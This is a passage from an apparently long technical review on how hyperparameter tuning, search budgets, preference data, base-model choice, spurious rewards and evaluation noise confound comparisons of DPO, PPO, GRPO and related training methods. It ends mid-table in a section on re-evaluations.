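The gap between the best and worst settings also overstates how much tuning would help someone who already has a reasonable setting. Mahadik and colleagues trained once per setting, so some of the 295-point gap may be random variation between training runs. Noise in the scoring is less likely to explain it, because the two judges ranked the 4B settings almost identically.

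### Borrowed settings

Researchers who cannot run their own search for the best settings often reuse settings from another model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues measured the resulting drop in performance as "regret", which is 0 if the reused setting is the best of those tested, 1 if it is the worst, and proportionally in between. The scores here are averages over all 11 benchmarks.

A learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with a beta of 0.01 was the best of the nine shared settings at both 0.6B and 1.7B. Its regret was 0.997 at 4B, where it was almost the worst, and 0.29 at 8B. The rankings of the nine settings also did not carry over between models of similar size from different families, with a correlation of −0.40 between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

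Settings also transferred badly between datasets, especially for the larger models:

| Regret | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Dolci setting, used on UltraFeedback | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best UltraFeedback setting, used on Dolci | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. This may have more to do with the length of training than with the content of the pairs. Training took 2,031 updates on Dolci but only 469 on UltraFeedback, and the best learning rate for these two models was four times as high on UltraFeedback, which would roughly make up for the shorter run.

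A study that uses one setting per loss across several models may therefore worsen each loss's results by a different amount on each model. When the ranking of two losses reverses between model sizes, as it did for SimPO and DPO in Li's experiments with a beta of 0.1 for both, the settings could be the cause.

### Choosing what to tune for

Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor guide for choosing a setting, although it is the method that takes the least compute. The setting with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.53 over all benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat tests, and at 0.6B it was the worst setting for chat. This is partly because beta appears in the loss, so losses at different betas are on different scales. But even when learning rates were compared at a fixed beta, the correlation between loss and benchmark scores ranged from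 −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

An earlier search in the same project had milder results. It covered a wider range of settings, started from different SFT models and looked directly for the lowest validation loss. Average regret was 0.21 over all benchmarks and 0.16 on the static ones, but 0.39 on chat. Validation loss may be good enough to rule out very bad settings but not to rank reasonable ones.

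Using benchmarks to choose settings requires deciding which benchmarks to use. The table gives the learning rate, in millionths, of the best setting for each group of tests.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tests | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Static tests | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At 8B and 14B, the best learning rates for the static tests and the chat tests differ by a factor of ten. Several of these values are at the edge of the range tested, so the true optima may be further apart. The static tests also had low average correlations with one another, between −0.10 and 0.27, while those among the chat tests were fairly high, at 0.47 to 0.84. If researchers tune a loss for chat and then test it on mathematics, a low score may reflect the choice of tuning target more than the loss.

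Using small models is a poor way to save compute in these experiments. The two judges' overall chat rankings of the nine shared settings had correlations of at least 0.90 for models with 1.7B parameters or more, but −0.27 at 0.6B, possibly because the smallest models' responses were too similar to tell apart.

### The best of many runs

Trying more settings raises the best score even when no setting is better than another. Suppose that two methods are equally good, that every setting of either has the same true score, and that measured scores vary around it independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of $k$ scores then exceeds the true score by an average of

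$$2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$.

| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead over a single baseline run | 0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

A researcher who tries 25 settings of a new method and runs the baseline once should expect a lead of 3.9 points from luck alone. Trying five settings of the baseline reduces the expected lead to 1.6 points. The new method has a 25 in 26 chance of beating a single baseline run, because each of the 26 equivalent runs is equally likely to score highest. This probability holds even if the scores are not normally distributed.

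The size of the lead depends on the assumptions. A standard deviation of 2 points is close to the 2.27 in Li's five DPO runs, but Li's three repeated runs gave 0.6, which would reduce the lead from 3.9 points to 1.2. Scores are also not fully independent, because all the models answer the same questions. A correlation of 0.5 between scores would reduce the lead from 3.9 points to 2.8.

In a real search some settings are better than others, so the winner's lead is partly deserved. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance of true quality across settings and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise. If both are normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average setting that is real is, on average,

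$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

With equal variances and a total standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 25 settings still leads by 3.9 points, but only half of that lead would remain in a retest with new training runs and new questions. A retest removes the part of the lead due to luck but does not make the comparison fair, because the baseline might have gained just as much from its own search.

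*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) provides an example with both components. For one new method, it tries five values of a setting that governs how heavily training relies on numerical ratings of the responses. The AlpacaEval win rates are 2.4%, 17.7%, 19.1%, 23.5% and 19.6%, with standard errors of up to 1.5 points. The first value is clearly bad. The best value leads the second best by 3.9 points with a standard error of about 2, so some of the lead could be luck, and the paper chose the best value by this same win rate. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) acknowledges about its own intervals.

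### Expected performance by budget

A single best score also hides how much searching it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. If $B$ randomly chosen settings gave scores $v_1\le v_2\le\dots\le v_B$, they estimate the expected best of $n$ trials as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\Big(\frac{i}{B}\Big)^n-\Big(\frac{i-1}{B}\Big)^n\right].$$

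The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. If four trials scored 50, 52, 54 and 60, the expected best score is 54 for a budget of one trial and 56 for two. The calculation needs no extra training.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better with more. A table of best scores would show only the network's advantage.

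Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is too low on average, because it can draw the same trial twice. Averaging over the six distinct pairs in the example instead gives 56.7. They also found that 95% confidence intervals computed by a common method contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 trials.

Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, derived reliable confidence bands, but in their experiments, bounding the curve for the first $k$ trials at 80% confidence took about $6.25k$ trials, so 25 trials are enough only for budgets of up to four. In one of their examples, two samples of 25 trials led to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtakes another. All these methods also assume random search, whereas most preference-training studies use small grids chosen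 by hand.

Even without a curve, the number of trials helps readers interpret a result. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, a larger budget would not have changed the verdict. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could explain the win. Readers often cannot tell which case applies. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

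### Rules for a fair search

The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trials, so that each has the same chance of benefiting from a lucky run. Papers often break this rule. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries 11 values of its own method's extra setting but only six values of SimPO's. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 15 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO but only three values of beta for DPO.

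But giving each method the same number of tuning trials is not enough if the search ranges suit one method better. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, trained an image classifier with three optimizers: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. When they tuned only the learning rate, both forms of gradient descent beat Adam. When they also tuned a constant in Adam's formula that researchers usually leave alone, all three performed equally well. They stress that significance tests do not guard against this problem, because the tests treat the chosen ranges as given.

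Equal compute is a more practical rule when one algorithm needs much more compute per run than another. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, a PPO run took three days and a DPO run nine hours, so eight DPO runs fit into the time of one PPO run, not counting the time to train PPO's reward model. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eight equivalent runs would beat a single run by 2.8 points on average. A comparison at equal compute can show which algorithm is the better choice for a developer with a fixed compute budget, but a win for DPO under this rule might not mean that its objective is better.

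Using each inventor's default settings takes little effort, and it keeps a method from being judged on settings chosen by people who do not know how to tune it. But Mahadik's results suggest that even good defaults for DPO can fail on a new dataset. Defaults for an old baseline can be just as bad. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW, the standard optimizer, up to twice as fast. Researchers had claimed speedups of that size over the same recipe for several newer optimizers.

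The most demanding rule is to tune every method until more tuning stops helping. Wen and colleagues did this for 11 optimizers on models with up to half a billion parameters, adjusting one setting at a time until no change improved the result, and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion parameters. The optimizers' inventors had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Against the tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was about 1.1 times.

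*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and nine proposed improvements to it. Of 64 papers on LoRA variants, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues searched learning rates over three orders of magnitude, the ten methods' peak scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. On mathematics with Qwen3 0.6B, the highest and lowest peak scores were 0.84 points apart, although the best learning rates for two of the methods differed by a factor of ten.

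Both studies show that large published gains shrink once the baseline is tuned thoroughly, though neither study compares preference losses. They also show that some differences remain after tuning. In Wen's study, the best new optimizers were still about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on small models.

Exhaustive tuning also makes small differences in budget matter less. In the example above, going from one trial to five adds 2.3 points, while going from 50 to 100 adds half a point. The winners still need a retest, because both scores are partly due to luck.

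A drawback of tuning is the compute it takes, which short runs can reduce. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4B, the setting that led at that point also finished best. Short runs are riskier for comparing algorithms. Wen and colleagues saw optimizers change rank late in training as the learning rate fell. A reasonable compromise is to use short runs to discard poor settings within each method, then compare the methods on full runs.

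Tuning to saturation is the best of these rules for supporting a claim about the objective itself, because under the others the losing method may only have been further from its best settings. Equal compute is better for advising a developer who must choose a method and pay for the search.

### Is ease of tuning a merit?

Some researchers promote a method partly because it needs less tuning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant of SimPO that sets the margin $\gamma$ separately for each pair. The variant was motivated by DPO's results on MT-Bench, where DPO did badly at every beta they tried except 0.01, in some cases worse than the SFT model it started from.

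Research on LoRA shows that a method that works at most settings may not have the highest peak score. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, against 52.8% for ordinary LoRA. But across the full range of learning rates, ordinary LoRA reached a higher peak than most of the variants. The study attributes this to ordinary LoRA's very small initial gradients, which make it learn too little when the learning rate is also small. LoRA-GA's 11-point lead would disappear at a higher learning rate, so it benefits only someone who can't raise the rate.

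Ease of tuning is therefore a merit of an algorithm as a tool, but the claim that a method is easy to tune is different from the claim that its objective produces better models, and it needs its own evidence. A curve of expected performance by tuning budget can supply some of that evidence, since an easily tuned method will do well after one or two trials. But the result depends on the search range. Lourie and colleagues note that any method tunes quickly if the range is small enough, and inventors who have spent months with their method know where to look. A stronger test would fix one setting per method in advance and measure its regret on models and datasets that the inventors never used.

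## Experiments that change the data or the base model

The comparisons of PPO, DPO and DPO's variants change the algorithm and try to hold the data and starting model fixed. Other researchers have kept one algorithm and changed the preference data or the base model, which directly measures the effects of these confounders. When they also test a second objective or reward on each dataset or model, they can see whether its advantage over the first depends on the dataset or model used.

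### Five datasets and one DPO recipe

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with the same training settings on five public preference datasets. Two are general mixtures, TuluDPO (used for Tülu 3) and a smaller one called ORPO, like the loss. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs covers only programming. The researchers trained eight SFT models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and averaged each model's scores over 14 benchmarks. The table shows three of the eight models. Its last row is UltraMix, a mixture they selected from all five datasets.

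| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.9 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 | 52.0 |

TuluDPO was the best of the five original datasets on all eight models, but the ranking of the other four varied by model. The ORPO mixture beat UltraFeedback by 0.7 points on Llama but trailed it by 3.9 on SmolLM3, where training on the ORPO mixture made the SFT model worse. The average gap between pairs of the five datasets was 1.9 points on Llama and 1.1 on Qwen, less than the 2.5 points in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

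Despite its title, the study cannot show whether data or algorithms matter more, because every run used DPO. Using the same settings for every dataset may also have favoured some of them, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate and beta for DPO change with the data.

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues rated the quality and difficulty of every prompt and scored both responses in each pair with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the reward model's scores contradicted the preference label on 20% to 30% of pairs. Their first mixture kept 170,000 pairs with good prompts and preference labels that matched the reward model's scores. Models trained on it scored on average only 0.2 points higher than those trained on TuluDPO, and two of the eight scored lower. Because results were weak on code and instruction following, they added 17,000 pairs on mathematics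 and code and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and all eight models scored higher with it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

Most of that lead came from the revisions, which were made in response to scores on the same benchmarks. The lead averages 2.3 points on the Llama and Qwen models used to guide the revisions and 1.4 points on the other six models. The smaller figure is the better estimate, though it may still be too high because those six were scored on the same benchmarks. A 1.4-point lead is about twice PPO's average lead over DPO in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, which used other benchmarks.

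### Chosen and rejected responses

A dataset can be better in many ways at once. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked which half of the preference pair matters more. They show that if chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

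They use this formula to argue that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. Changing the rejected responses may matter little if it affects only responses that are rarely chosen.

The experiments started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and DPO then trained the checkpoint on pairs of responses from different ranks. Each score is an average over three runs.

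| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | None | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Replacing the worst rejected responses with high-ranked ones lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points, while replacing the best chosen responses with low-ranked ones lowered it by 10.7. On GSM8K, scores for the four sets of pairs differed by at most 1.4 points.

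A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan, Cai and colleagues separated these effects. When they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap about the same, AlpacaEval scores rose by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. When they kept the chosen responses and widened the gap, scores rose by 0.8 and 1.4 points. The changes differed in size, but chosen quality still had the larger effect per unit on the reward model's scale, at 2.3 to 4.0 points compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for the gap.

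They also tested an online version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model generates the rejected ones. In theory, this is close to SFT when beta is small. The loss pushes down the model's own samples, but the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero, which leaves mostly the push toward the chosen responses. With the best UltraFeedback responses, SFT scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval and 79.5% on GSM8K, and online DPO scored 37.6% and 79.7%. From this data alone, the choice of objective would seem to hardly matter. Rejected responses could still be useful, though. Ordinary DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones beat SFT on all five benchmarks and online DPO on four.

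### Learning from weak pairs

Geng and Lambert describe an experiment that started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint but had a very different result. SFT on responses from either of two small Llama models lowered the GSM8K score, while DPO on pairs of the two models' responses raised it. The fairer comparison for DPO is SFT on the better model's responses, since SFT on preference data normally uses the chosen responses.

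Combining the two studies gives a two-by-two table of changes in the GSM8K score:

| Objective | Weak chosen responses (Llama 3B) | Strong chosen responses (best of UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −5.7 | +2.7 |
| DPO | +5.5 | +2.9 |

DPO leads SFT by 11.2 points in the first column and by 0.2 in the second. Data and objective therefore interact, so neither "DPO is better than SFT" nor "weak data is bad" is true in general. The size of the interaction is a rough estimate because the studies used different prompts and settings, and the second column uses online DPO. Ordinary DPO would lead SFT by 0.9 points on the same strong data.

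Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found the same pattern within a single study. They removed responses by models stronger than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from UltraFeedback, then trained that model on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT and rose to 64.5 with DPO. They hypothesize that preference training can use the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than the model's own.

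One test used the number of bold section headings as a simple measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the preference and followed it far beyond the heading counts in the examples.

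SFT pulls the model toward everything in a response, including its mistakes. DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected response, so features that the two responses share tend to cancel. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely a student, its better teacher and its worse teacher agree with the correct classifier, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels can improve it if

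$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's own errors. With values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%, and the left side is 0.072. For most pairs of teachers in a problem with many dimensions, $s$ is close to zero and the student improves, provided that training stops before the teachers' errors accumulate. The condition can fail if the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does.

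This seems to contradict Pan, Cai and colleagues, who think it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses, but their formula allows it. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the better one makes up 50% of the reference policy's outputs, 50% of the rejected responses and 60% of the chosen responses. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the better answer 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power, and the optimal policy gives the better answer 98% of the time.

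The two studies do agree that very weak chosen responses limit the gain. Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes in every combination and found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered little once it matched that of the model being trained. Above that level, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses predicted the gain better, up to a gap of about half a point on a five-point scale. Their best small-model recipe used Qwen2.5 3B's responses as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected. It brought the Tülu checkpoint to an average of 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o. However, pairing chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 14B or 32B model made the checkpoint worse, perhaps because DPO made it less likely to produce the rejected responses,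 which were better than its own.

Delta learning also worked with SimPO, so the advantage over imitation is not specific to DPO's formula. A paper that compares a new pairwise loss with SFT on weak pairs could therefore report a large gain that most other pairwise losses would also produce.

### Random rewards on different model families

The base model can matter as much as the data. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks the answers and there are no preference pairs. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with GRPO and changed only the reward. The standard version rewarded correct answers. Other versions rewarded the answer the model had given most often before training, one particular wrong answer, or any answer placed in a box. The random version rewarded each response with a probability of 50%,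 regardless of its content.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports later experiments with similar rewards on two models, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows starting accuracy on MATH-500 and the change in points after training with each reward. The first column comes from Shao and colleagues and the other two from *Mirage or Method?*.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
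|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 49.4 | 40.8 | 32.5 |
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Majority answers | +27.1 | +28.6 | +5.2 |
| Wrong answers | +24.1 | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Random | +21.4 | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Boxed answers | +13.8 | +14.5 | −1.0 |

Rewards with no information about the correct answer helped both Qwen models but not the Llama model. Shao and colleagues found the same split across their ten models. On two versions of OLMo 2, only the reward for correct answers produced a clear gain. Someone who tested the random reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have presented it as a method that needs no labels and achieves almost three quarters of the usual improvement.

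### Why random rewards can help

One explanation is that training brings out behaviour the base model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. Of those answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

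Shao and colleagues also tested this habit by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code even more often than the math model but was more accurate without it. Nearly all of its improvement from training came from questions on which it stopped using code, the opposite of the change that helped the math model, which belongs to the same family.

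Code explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any answer containing code, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. The model's starting score is also unusually easy to change. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt alone, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what changing the prompt achieves.

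A second explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions were in the pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any of the questions. This is strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen many of the MATH-500 questions.

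Showing that memory caused the gains is harder. Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model's performance improved steadily with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and collapsed with reversed rewards. But besides being new, these problems differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations with decimal answers, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps on competition problems might not help on these.

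The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests are a closer match because their problems are similar in kind. On the 2024 contest, Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 contest, held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. These results are consistent with contamination, though each contest has only 30 problems.

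*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of the conclusion, because a model could start answering a question correctly for other reasons.

### Bias in the GRPO update

Under random rewards, each response is equally likely to receive positive or negative credit, so the updates should cancel on average. Neither a useful habit nor a memorized answer explains why the model still drifts in a consistent direction. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the drift to clipping, the limit on step size that GRPO takes from PPO.

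Clipping stops upward pushes on a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion, usually 20%, and stops downward pushes once it has fallen by more than that. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 1, so clipping can only stop the downward pushes on it, leaving only upward ones. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely should become more likely.

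Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the algorithm was responsible by giving random rewards to several algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLoo and REBEL, which have no clipping, did not change performance. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They then tested the algorithms on a choice between two equally good options, with no language involved. GRPO shifted the model toward whichever option was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE did not.

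Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. In the main experiment by Shao and colleagues, however, runs without clipping did not reproduce the gain in 650 steps. Those runs varied greatly between seeds, so a few runs with or without clipping are weak evidence about the average. A small correction could also matter over hundreds of steps if it always points the same way while the larger part averages out.

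Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. In their formula, the expected damage to a group of $G$ answers with $n_c$ correct is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which shrinks as $n_c$ rises from $G/2$ toward $G$. But this expected damage equals the full benefit of accurate rewards, so the expected push toward correct answers is zero however strong the model is. The formula can explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve.

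Their experiments are more informative than the formula. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen. This result does not rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the model's base and its teacher.

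These explanations can all be partly true. A biased update could push the model toward its most likely answers, and a good habit or a memorized solution could make those answers correct more often than its average answer. The rewards for wrong or boxed answers can change the model without such a bias, because they depend on what the model writes.

### Prior strength on the task

*Mirage or Method?* tries to separate memory from ability by finding tasks that a model is good at but has probably not seen. It measures prior strength as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which can be high even when a single answer is usually wrong. It sorts model-task pairs into three groups. Qwen on mathematics has high prior strength and likely contamination. The other two groups show no sign of contamination. Prior strength is low for Llama on mathematics and for both models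 on most logic puzzles, but high for both models on two parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems with unfamiliar rules.

The table gives accuracy before and after training for those two parts, Operation and Counterfactual, and for SynLogic, a set of puzzles on which both models are weak.

| Task and model | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
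| Operation, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Operation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Counterfactual, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Counterfactual, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| SynLogic, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| SynLogic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The Operation results are good evidence that random rewards can help without contamination and can help Llama as well as Qwen. The same Llama model lost 5.7 points on MATH-500, so model family alone does not determine the outcome. The other rows fit the theory less well. Wrong-answer rewards lowered both models' Counterfactual scores, and random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points despite its low prior strength. Prior strength seems to be a useful predictor, but two models and two clean tasks are too few to show that it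 is decisive.

The study also compared learning from all answers, from correct answers only and from wrong answers only. On MATH-500, Qwen's scores were similar, at 71.0%, 70.3% and 68.7%. On SynLogic, the scores were 42.6%, 24.8% and 1.5%. Researchers who compare algorithms only on tasks where the base model is already strong may therefore miss large differences between them and credit a method with ability that the model already had.

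### What one model family can show

A result on one model family is good evidence that a method works on that family for similar tasks. It can also refute a universal claim, such as the claim that reinforcement learning needs accurate rewards to raise a benchmark score. It doesn't show that the objective or reward will help other models, or even change them in the same way. Testing a second family with different pretraining data, or a task on which the first family starts out weak, is more informative than testing another size of Qwen2.5.

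A control can make even a result from a single model family more useful. The ICML 2026 summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a diagnostic baseline. In *Mirage or Method?*, correct rewards raised MATH-500 scores by 30.2 points for Qwen and 6.1 for Llama, but they beat random rewards by 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama. The information in the reward may therefore have helped both models about equally. This comparison needs several seeds because random rewards can raise or lower a model's score.

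For preference training, the equivalent control is to reverse or shuffle the labels. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model, and also trained it with the labels reversed. The average score rose by 0.4 points with the correct labels and fell by 0.7 with the reversed ones. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that it came from the preferences and not from extra training alone.

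## Re-evaluations and failed replications

Published gains can change when someone measures them again. The easiest way to remeasure them is to run models released by other groups through the same test. This can correct faulty scores but does not remove any confounding.

### Testing the same models again

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models trained to solve mathematics problems, most of which were built on the same few base models. To measure how much a score changes when the model stays the same, they first ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, which here affect only the sampling of answers. On the 2024 AIME contest, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, scores varied by up to 15 points.

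They describe this variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its percentage score is

$$\frac{100}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30}p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\frac{50}{\sqrt{30}}\approx 9.1.$$

In the paper's main results, the standard deviation across runs is mostly between 3 and 7 points. If it is 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 7-point lead could easily be luck. Averaging ten runs, the paper's recommended minimum for small tests, reduces the noise by about two thirds.

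The test setup also affects scores. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, shifted scores by up to 15 points. One model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even when averaged over several runs. If each average covers ten runs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest, so hardware may account for only part of the difference. Two testing programs both scored one model at 26.6%, but one scored another model at 22.2% and the other scored it at 17.7%.

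Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-tested some of the same models with matched budgets, meaning that every model had the same number of attempts at each problem. One program checked all the answers. Unmatched budgets can favour a new model, for example if it gets credit when any of several attempts succeeds while its base model gets only one. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for three models trained with RL and, in the first row, the model they all started from.

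| Model | As reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | – | 28.7 | 31.2 |
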